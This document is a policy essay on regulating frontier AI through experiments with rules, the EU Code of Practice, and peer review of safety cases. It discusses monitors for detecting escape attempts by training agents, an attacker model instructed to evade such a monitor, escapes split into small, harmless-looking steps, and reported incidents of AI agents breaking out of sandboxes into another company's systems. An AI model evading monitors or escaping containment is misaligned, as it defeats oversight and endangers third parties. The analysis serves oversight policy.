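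The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. Its *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) calls variation the key to learning from rules. Rules can vary between places, periods or regulated parties, and the most reliable way to vary them is at random. ACUS takes an example from Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin, in which an authority raises or lowers the speed limit on randomly chosen roads. Drivers see the sign and needn't know that they are part of an experiment. If accidents then fall on the roads with lower limits relative to the others, the only explanation besides the lower limit is chance, which becomes unlikely with enough roads.

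Few companies develop frontier AI, which limits what a randomized experiment can show. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers to run a second monitor, there would be 20 possible choices. Even if the chosen three then had the three best safety records, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. No other ranking of the six would be stronger evidence that the monitor helped, so the experiment could at best be fairly suggestive.

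Assigning the second monitor to training runs at random would work better. A developer with 200 runs could use it on 100 and compare how many planted violations the staff detected in each group. Planted violations are useful because testers can produce as many as they need, while real escapes should be too rare for a comparison.

ACUS is cautious about randomising rules. Treating similar companies differently can raise legal objections, distort competition, and leave some people less protected than others. Companies that know they are in an experiment may also change their behaviour to influence the result. These worries are smaller if every run already has the safeguards officials consider indispensable and the experiment tests only an extra one.

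A goal-based rule creates some variation without a lottery, because developers choose different safeguards. ACUS suggests something similar for ordinary rules, where an agency can grant waivers to firms with a promising alternative and later compare the results. But firms that volunteer for a safeguard may differ from those that don't. A careful developer might adopt a second monitor, build a better sandbox and hire better staff, and a regulator couldn't tell from its good record which of these mattered. With hundreds of firms, a statistician could try to correct for these differences, but six firms provide little data for doing so.

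### A two-period model

Whether an early rule is worth having depends on how likely someone is to revise it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

There are two periods, and costs are in arbitrary units. An authority that adopts a rule now does not know which rule is best, and this uncertainty costs 4 per period. Experience with the rule can cut the cost to 2 in the second period, but only if the authority actually revises it, which happens with probability *q*. The expected cost of starting early is

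4 + 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 8 − 2*q*.

If the authority waits instead, having no rule causes a loss of 4.5 in the first period. Officials still learn something passively, from research and from incidents that become public, so the rule they adopt in the second period results in a loss of 3. The total loss from waiting is therefore 7.5. Starting early results in a smaller loss if 8 − 2*q* is less than 7.5, that is, if *q* exceeds 0.25.

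So in this example the authority should start early if the chance of revision is better than one in four. The answer changes a good deal if the reports are poor or the early rule does damage:

| Assumption | Expected cost of starting early | Starting early beats waiting if |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8 − 2*q* | *q* is above 0.25 |
| Reports are half as useful: revision cuts the cost only to 3 | 8 − *q* | *q* is above 0.5 |
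| Reports are uninformative | 8 | Never |
| The rule does extra harm of 1 per period until revised | 10 − 3*q* | *q* is above about 0.83 |
| The rule does extra harm of 1.5 per period until revised | 11 − 3.5*q* | Never |

Reports might be uninformative because developers all file the same reassuring text, or because models behave differently in tests. A rule that accepted a sandbox as sufficient could cause extra harm if developers then spent less on monitoring. If the authority revises the rule late, halfway through the second period, that period costs 3 instead of 2, the same as if the reports were half as useful.

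The model is biased towards waiting in one respect, because it treats the later adoption of a rule as certain. A legislature that fails to revise old rules may also fail to pass new ones. If a rule arrives in the second period only with probability *p*, and having none continues to cost 4.5, waiting costs 9 − 1.5*p*. On the original figures, an early rule that is never revised costs 8, so even that would be better than waiting when *p* is below two-thirds.

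A late rule may also achieve less than an early one. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good at the beginning, when officials know least. By the time they know more, the disease may have spread too far for border closures to work.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) says that rules are generally more likely to persist than to be revisited, even when the evidence suggests a need for change. The American record suggests that a realistic value for *q* depends largely on who promised the review. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept their own promises of regular review, but the air quality reviews, which outsiders could enforce in court, did happen, though late. Bennear and Wiener also found that agencies are more likely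 to conduct periodic reviews when a statute specifically requires them. If an AI regulator only promised to review its rule in two years, *q* might not reach even the one-in-four threshold. With a statutory duty it probably would, although delays could raise the threshold to one in two.

The model is not useful for analyzing an accident from which nobody recovers, because there would be no second period in which to use the lesson. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes a similar exception to its default for technologies that could have extreme outcomes. It recommends that regulators specify those outcomes and use scenarios to plan for them before they occur. The model also leaves out firms that delay compliance because they expect the rule to change. Such delays would make the early rule less valuable.

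### Radical optionality

Some current proposals seek the benefits of early learning without an early rule. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI and his co-author Christoph Winter call theirs "radical optionality". Bullock (2026) argues that governments should avoid over-regulating AI in the short term but build the capacity to regulate very advanced systems competently if these arrive. Governments would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report and disclose more, and make it easier for public bodies to hire experts. Bullock claims that such steps can improve security without significantly harming innovation.

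In the model, this amounts to waiting while learning more. If better reporting cut the second-period cost of waiting from 3 to 2.5, waiting would cost 7, and an early rule would need a chance of revision, *q*, above 0.5 to beat it. But the expert staff whom Bullock wants governments to hire would also revise an early rule, so hiring them would raise *q*.

Whether Bullock would accept a provisional safety case rule probably depends on the powers it gives officials. He rejects rules that would restrict the development of frontier models until developers can adequately prove them safe, and letting a regulator refuse a training run for lack of a convincing safety case would come close to that. He does accept rules that require companies to reduce risks but leave them broad discretion over how. A rule that required companies to write and file safety cases, but gave officials no power of refusal,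 would fit his approach fairly well. Officials would also learn more from the filed cases than from incident reports alone.

Bullock expects people who are confident that strict regulation would do more good than harm to think his proposal too weak, and he replies that they should still prefer it to the status quo. He also expects that libertarians may fear that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. He admits that he can't rule out abuse, but thinks companies would rather face a competent regulator than an incompetent one if the public suddenly demanded action. This is plausible, though it assumes that the regulator will stay competent. One reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there.

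Another reader pointed out that it is hard to decide when to use the option. Kolt and colleagues looked at four existing AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and found that each can be changed but none specifies what information should lead to a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. But it allows a framework to be changed without learning from experience. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the four, a 2023 executive order, and a president can do that without any review of how the order has worked.

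A regulator could at least write down what it hopes to learn. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that the official record of each new rule distinguish what officials can reasonably estimate, what they must learn by observation, and what is a value judgement. For the coding agent in the earlier example, officials could estimate how long it takes to shut down a job. They would have to learn whether failed escape attempts in tests predict behaviour in real training. The target of one break-in per 10,000 runs is a value judgement, so reports cannot show that it is correct.

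Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, would go further and fix some responses in advance, so that a particular capability or pattern of incidents automatically triggered stricter controls. He also proposes a review every three or six months. His framework synthesizes other work, and he has not tested it. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) sets out the general principle that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change fast and there is more to learn, and less frequent where each review burdens the agency and society more. Both considerations apply strongly to frontier AI. An agency that reviewed its rules every quarter would complete 20 reviews in five years, a period the Environmental Protection Agency has often found too short for one, so each review would have to be far smaller. The agency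 might check only whether any incident since the last review had refuted a claim on which current safety cases rely.

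## The EU Code of Practice as a co-drafted and revisable rule

The EU's Code of Practice already contains something close to the triggers and frequent reviews that Xavier proposes. It is also probably the nearest thing in AI regulation to the experimentalist cycle, because companies and many outsiders helped to shape it and it came with arrangements for revising it. Companies have been able to sign it since the summer of 2025, which is long enough to see how those arrangements fit together and which companies have not signed, but not to know whether anyone will revise the text.

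### Who wrote the Code

In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested legal norms for the largest models. They proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The final Act contains binding duties, but for the most advanced models these are very general. A developer must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that only the most capable models could cause. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice.

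The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code. Nine of them, including Samwald and Bengio, wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the part relevant to safety cases. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. They made over 1,600 written submissions, and the experts also drew on 40 workshops.

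The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments on each. Model developers also had their own workshops. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

The second draft was nearly twice as long as the first and introduced key performance indicators, which would have helped outsiders measure how well a company was keeping its commitments. The third draft dropped them. In a note that Digital Watch Observatory's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces, the chairs explained that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and warned readers not to expect indicators in the final text. The third draft had sixteen commitments for the most advanced models and the final chapter has ten, though some of the difference may come from merging commitments.

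Protections for whistleblowers also disappeared, as Prović (2025) points out in *From Code to Compliance*. (Prović works at the AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity.) The final text refers to the EU's existing directive on whistleblowers, which probably doesn't protect employees in the United States. A promise not to retaliate against staff who go to the authorities remains only as one example of how a company might show a healthy risk culture.

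It is hard to tell who obtained which change. The AI Office stated one preference publicly, in a note in the second draft suggesting that the discussion of systemic risk might belong in its guidelines, since the Act already defines the term. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that companies were complaining at the time that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. They are therefore the obvious candidates for having pushed to remove the indicators, but the drafters may also have concluded that nobody yet knew what to measure.

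An experimentalist would regret that the Code lacks indicators. But committing to a bad measure in 2025 would also have caused problems, as the early American standard for airborne particles did.

### Its place in the law

Article 56 of the AI Act makes codes of practice voluntary. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which member states are represented, assess whether a code is adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that they found this code adequate.

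The AI Office can still find a signatory in breach of the Act, however, because following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Even if every signatory relied on a well-tested sandbox that the Code's measures allowed, the AI Office could find after a break-in that a company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. The Act requires companies to mitigate the risk, and the Code only describes a way to do so. This is sensible for a provisional rule, since a mistake in the Code doesn't bind the regulator. But it gives companies less certainty, and certainty is much of what they hoped to gain by signing.

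The Act gives more weight to a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, than to a code of practice. A company that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Standards take years to write, so the Act treats codes of practice as a stopgap until one exists. The Commission had not asked for a standard when it endorsed the Code, so the Code may remain in use for a long time.

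If a drafting process fails to produce an adequate code, the Commission can impose common rules. It can also give an existing code "general validity" across the EU. On one reading, this would make the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that never signed it.

However, redrafting the Code cannot take it beyond the Act. The Commission itself says the Code creates no new obligations and doesn't extend existing ones. Because the legislature fixed the goal, the arrangement is closer to planned adaptation than to full experimentalism.

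### What can change, and who changes it

The text of the Code is only one of several things that can change, and the others can change faster.

| What changes | What prompts the change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A company's Model Report on a particular model | Grounds to think its justification has failed; otherwise every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The company |
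| A company's safety framework | Grounds to think it inadequate; otherwise a reassessment every 12 months | The company |
| The official reading of the Code | New guidance | The AI Office |
| The text of the Code | A review at least every two years | The AI Office proposes, and each company decides whether to sign |

A company's framework describes how it assesses risks, which levels of risk it accepts, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. Under Measure 1.3, the company must reassess the framework every 12 months from the day it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include a change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and safeguards that have become less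 effective.

An incident at another company also counts if it involves a similar model and suggests that the risks from the company's own models are unacceptable. So when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google arguably had to ask whether their own frameworks relied too heavily on sandboxes.

In the assessment, the company must consider whether the framework suits the models it expects to develop over the next 12 months, and list any departures from the framework with reasons. Whenever it changes the framework, it adds a changelog that explains how and why, and gives the AI Office unredacted access within five business days. Prović hopes that the documents companies produce under the Code will show which risk assessments turned out to be predictive. The changelogs would be useful for checking this, but the public gets at most a summary of the framework.

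Model Reports can change more often, because the conditions that a company lists as defeating its justification also trigger an update. A company that relies on its sandbox might write that its argument fails if an agent of similar ability escapes from a comparable one. After such an escape, the company must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. The company also judges for itself whether the grounds for an update exist, and it seldom has a reason to decide early that its argument has failed.

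The Code also contains a standard that rises without amendment. Signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and their methods for testing models and estimating risks must meet the same standard. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best at any given time.

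Suppose every developer uses one monitor to watch its agents during training, and a university group then shows that a second, independent monitor catches most of the escapes the first one misses. A single monitor is still best practice, but two monitors may now be the state of the art. Signatories would often have to add the second monitor, unless they could conclusively rule out the risk with less. Once they had all added it, two monitors would be best practice, and the state of the art would be something more advanced.

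Requiring state-of-the-art methods helps keep the rules from going out of date, but nobody keeps a list of which methods qualify. Each company makes the initial judgement itself, and the most advanced method may be one that a rival hasn't published. The AI Office can ask a signatory to justify its choice of method, but it needs staff who know the field well enough to disagree with the answer. The Code's safety and security chapter does encourage companies to share what they find. Signatories agree that a method deserves consideration for wider adoption if its developer can show that it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

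The AI Office can change what the Code means in practice without amending the text, because signatories agree to read the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the office on the Act. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* describes an early example from July 2026, when the office explained some of its readings to the Signatory Taskforce, a forum it chairs. The office said that evidence on how people actually use a model can inform the assessment of its risks. It also wanted companies to use "marginal risk" clauses, which let them accept a danger because rivals' models already pose it, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof.

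The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, but at greater length. It combines a legal analysis of the wording with practice from other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist doesn't amend the commitment, but a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

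The Code's text changes most slowly. The two-year interval puts the AI Office's first review no later than the summer of 2027, when the office can take account of new technology, new risks and experience with the Act. But the interval comes from the Commission's published answers to questions about the Code. Article 56 only requires the office to encourage and facilitate review "as appropriate". The interval is therefore an agency's own promise, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that American agencies had kept promises of this kind.

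### Revision by invitation

The AI Office can only invite signatories to sign an updated Code. The European Commission also tells companies considering joining that they may withdraw at any time. A stricter version would therefore apply only to the companies that agreed to it.

Because a company can leave the Code and prove compliance in another way, there is a limit to how much a revision can demand. Suppose that following the present Code costs a company €10 million a year, and that proving compliance another way would cost €14 million. The company would probably accept a revision that raised the cost of the Code to €13 million. If the revision raised it to €16 million, the company would have a reason to leave, even if the extra €6 million bought a large improvement in safety. Concern for its reputation might keep it in at somewhat more than €14 million.

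The AI Office could get companies to accept a stricter Code by being tougher on those that do not sign. It could also tighten its guidance on the existing text without requiring companies to sign anything new. If some companies signed a new version and others kept to the old one, the office could presumably also decide that the old text was no longer adequate, leaving the companies that had kept to it without a code to rely on.

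A rule can become much stricter with the consent of those it binds, as it did in the tuna fishery. But the governments there had seen what happened to countries that stayed out, and the EU has not yet shown AI companies that they would face comparable consequences.

### The price of staying out

A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act. It must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the office knows less about how it works. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories are following the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

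The gap analysis gives the Code some influence even over companies that rejected it, because they may have to compare their own measures with it. But it is a mild penalty default, since it is mostly paperwork for a company with a large legal department. The serious penalties are in the Act. Prović puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover and notes that in extreme cases the AI Office can call for a model's removal from the market. Because these penalties also apply to signatories, they give companies a reason to comply with the Act but not necessarily to sign the Code.

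By September 2026, the Commission had listed 21 signatories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list.

This is a good turnout for a voluntary document, but the default may explain little of it. Prović observes that the required framework mirrors the safety policies that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, so signing probably changed less for them than the length of the Code suggests. Meta's refusal is better evidence about the default, because Meta had ample resources to sign and evidently found the terms for non-signatories tolerable, at least in 2025, when the AI Office could not yet fine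 anyone.

Enforcement may have changed the calculation since then. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit the Code. OpenAI had signed the Code a year earlier, so the timing suggests at most that the deadline focused its attention.

### The first requests for information

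The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after a one-year grace period. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, calls the office's approach before that date very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Companies with the most advanced models were also asked about systemic risk.

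Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's requests to 29 August and divides them into two groups. The first group concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

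The letters to those 30 companies, which were about copyright and training data, look like a penalty default in operation. The companies had skipped the cooperative process and then faced formal questions, with possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. On safety, however, the companies known to have received requests are OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code.

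Both companies had also told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the news became public, officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office then judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. This closely matches Mondaq's description of the August letters on safety, so the requests may be those letters.

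By November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to a press report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked, too, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

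The changelogs that Measure 1.3 requires should contain an answer to the question about changed practices, since a break-in by a company's own agents is a very clear ground for early reassessment. The companies may not have updated their frameworks yet, or the updates may have included too little detail. The Commission may also have wanted answers that it could fine the companies for if they were false.

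A legal dispute may limit how far these inquiries can go. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question. Signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But since the Code can't add to the Act, a company could argue that its promise covers no more than the Act does. The drafters took the principle of continuous assessment from the Act's own recitals, which gives the Commission a reply. If the company still won, the Code might not cover training runs like the one in the coding agent example. Revising the Code couldn't fix that, so the legislature would have to amend the Act.

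### Too much paperwork or too little checking

Companies' complaints about the burden of the Code have some merit. Prović finds it more prescriptive than earlier international commitments, with templates, timelines and formal structures that leave less room for interpretation. The Commission answers that signatories have less administrative work than companies that prove compliance on their own, and that small companies may send less detailed reports. This is a fair answer to a company deciding whether to sign, but it won't satisfy one that thinks the Act itself is too burdensome.

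The burden may also fall on more companies than the drafters intended. They expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 developers at a time. But the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Prović estimated that about 33 models already exceeded this threshold in mid-2025, though some presumably came from the same developer. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, so correcting this wouldn't require anyone to sign a new code.

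Civil society groups worry more about enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as reported evaluation results, and the Commission to follow up its information requests, if necessary, with its own evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market.

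The Code provides for some checking. A Model Report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples might reveal that a test was badly designed, but they would reveal very little about rare events. If an agent tried to escape in one run out of 1,000, the chance that five random runs would include an attempt is about half a percent. Outside evaluators also get access to the models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the company shows that a model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

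The critics are right that this depends on expert staff at the AI Office. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel makes up for part of what the Code lost in drafting, but it does not by itself protect employees who report problems.

Prović also wanted a formal mechanism for updating the Code's technical provisions on a regular and predictable schedule. The Commission does not appear to have begun a formal revision. When it last updated its answers about the Code, in July 2026, it still described revisions as a future step. This is acceptable, since the first review isn't due until 2027 and the AI Office had little enforcement experience to learn from. But the office can already correct many problems through how it interprets the text, without seeking new signatures, and it may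 find that easier than reopening the Code even when the review is due.

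## Comparing safety cases across developers

The AI Office receives safety frameworks and Model Reports from every signatory whose models pose systemic risk, so it is well placed to notice when one company relies on a safeguard that another has abandoned. But the Code sets out no procedure for comparing these documents, even though most of the learning in the experimentalist cycle should come from such comparison, or peer review.

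### One claim, two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each file a safety case for training a coding agent. Alder writes that its monitor reliably detects escape attempts, while Birch writes that the remaining risk from escapes is acceptably low. Nobody can compare these statements, so the regulator first has to make each developer argue for the same claim, such as that its monitor detects at least 99% of attempts to leave the training environment.

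Alder planted 2,000 violations, and its monitor caught 1,990 of them, or 99.5%. Birch gave another model a description of its monitor and told the model to evade it. The model made 300 attempts, and the monitor caught 285, or 95%. Birch's test was much harder, although Alder seems to meet the claim and Birch seems to fail it. A regulator who ranked the two developers on these figures would give Birch a reason to run an easier test next year.

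A reviewer would ask Alder who wrote the planted violations, whether its engineers had tuned the monitor on similar ones, and what the ten misses had in common. Suppose all ten came from a group of 40 in which the agent split its escape into small, harmless-looking steps. The monitor would then have caught only 75% of that group, and a capable agent might well choose that method. The reviewer would ask Birch whether the attacking model was as capable as the agent Birch plans to train, and why Birch wants to go ahead when its result fell short of 99%.

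The most useful thing the reviewer could do is have the companies swap tests. The results might look like this:

| | Alder's planted violations | Birch's informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's monitor | 99.5% caught | 80% caught |
| Birch's monitor | 99% caught | 95% caught |

The two monitors do about equally well on the easy test, but Birch's does far better against an opponent who knows how the monitor works. Alder must now either adopt Birch's design or give a good reason not to. Perhaps its agents train on machines with no outside connection, so the attempts its monitor missed would have failed anyway. A reviewer would need access to the machines to check this, and would otherwise have to take Alder's word for it. Without a duty to respond, Alder could ignore the reviewer's finding.

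The regulator would also learn that violations planted by a developer's own staff can make a monitor look better than it is, so the next version of the rule might require an informed attacker.

### How nuclear operators review each other

Nuclear power provides the strongest precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could put them all out of business, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament.

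INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team usually has 15 to 20 members, some on loan from other utilities, and spends about two weeks on site. They watch control room shifts, follow maintenance crews, interview staff, and judge what they see against the best practice they know from elsewhere. The plant's managers must respond to the findings, and the next team checks what they did. INPO also gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5.

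INPO shares the ratings with other utilities but not with the public. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives how each plant had scored. An executive with a poor score had to sit among peers whose companies his plant was putting at risk.

Besides embarrassment, utilities face pressure from their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up both pressures because it can shut a plant down. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the Commission's backing. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president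 then took his criticism to the utility's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

The industry's performance improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and well under one by the 2000s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% two decades later. But the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members.

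These figures also measure reliability better than they measure the danger of a catastrophe. American reactors have run for some 4,500 reactor-years since INPO's founding without another meltdown. By the rule for zero failures, that record puts the rate below about one in 1,500 per reactor-year. The Commission's benchmark for serious core damage is one in 10,000, so the record is still too short to show that the industry meets it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the Commission's inspectors had noticed.

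After the Chernobyl accident, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. It also sends teams of peers to members' plants, but it has less leverage because no single insurer or regulator backs it.

When American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a safer plant. AI companies lack this advantage because competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers.

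### What AI developers show each other

The EU's Signatory Taskforce is the official forum most like INPO. It met four times between January and July 2026. One subject was companies' forecasts of when their models will reach the next risk tier, a level of danger at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. The forecasts would be worth comparing, since two companies with similar models and very different forecasts can't both be right. The taskforce also discussed harmful manipulation, a risk that signatories have to assess although there is little agreement on how to measure it.

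The taskforce's fourth meeting, summarised in CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, also dealt with marginal-risk clauses. A company that invokes such a clause because of a rival's model has to judge how safe that model is, usually as an outsider. According to Digital Magazin, the office asked who decides whether a competitor's model is really less safe, but has not yet presented a method. A proper comparison of safety cases would supply the missing evidence. So far, though, the taskforce seems to have discussed how to interpret the Code without comparing companies' safety cases.

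OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to swapping tests in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's publicly available models. Both published their results in August. Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but also made them less useful. A company that only runs its own tests could easily miss such differences. But neither company could see how the other trained or monitored its models, so the exercise compared the models' behaviour but not the arguments for their safety.

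The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, passes warnings between its members. In 2025 the members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information can help a company that learns of a flaw in time, but it doesn't help anyone outside the Forum find out whether the company fixed the flaw.

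Outsiders can compare what companies publish. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the public documents of more than a dozen companies with the Code's third draft. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This comparison helps identify claims that several developers already make and could reasonably be required to defend. It can't show whether the companies do what they wrote, and the researchers explicitly avoid judging legal compliance.

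### Reviewers inside the companies

Checking what a company does requires someone inside it. METR, a non-profit evaluator that now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, has gone furthest in checking from the inside.

METR's review of a risk report from Anthropic is a good example of how to challenge a safety argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used its models, that there was very little risk of the models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument left out the danger of AI research speeding up considerably before it is fully automated. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence supported it, but found that the report did not establish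 that conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the published text.

A regulator who asked only whether the model was safe enough would have missed this distinction, which matters because the reassuring outside evidence may not exist for the next model. But METR was reviewing one company, and much of the evidence was private. Its updated review lists internal test suites and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of accelerating research, which rival companies could not have checked.

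METR had wider access in a pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR could have asked each company why it did things differently from the others. Instead, it combined its company-level assessments into one public assessment of the industry, as it had planned (METR, 2025). *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) explains that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. Publishing an industry-wide assessment was probably necessary to get all four to take part.

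On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, under which six METR employees now have offices at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

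OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are more limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they cannot access the company's internal chat and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He concludes that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, may interview.

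Even so, Apollo's assignment would suit a comparison very well. Six people will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

If Anthropic and Google let reviewers test the same four claims by similar methods, a regulator could compare the companies' evidence and ask why it differed. At present, each company negotiates the scope of testing with its own evaluators.

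### The Paris call

Governments have begun to ask for common methods. On 9 November 2026, France and five other countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists Hugging Face as a signatory, so both sides of the July break-in signed.

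According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will set up a shared framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers also agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the common technical standards are meant to make the safety of different models easier to compare.

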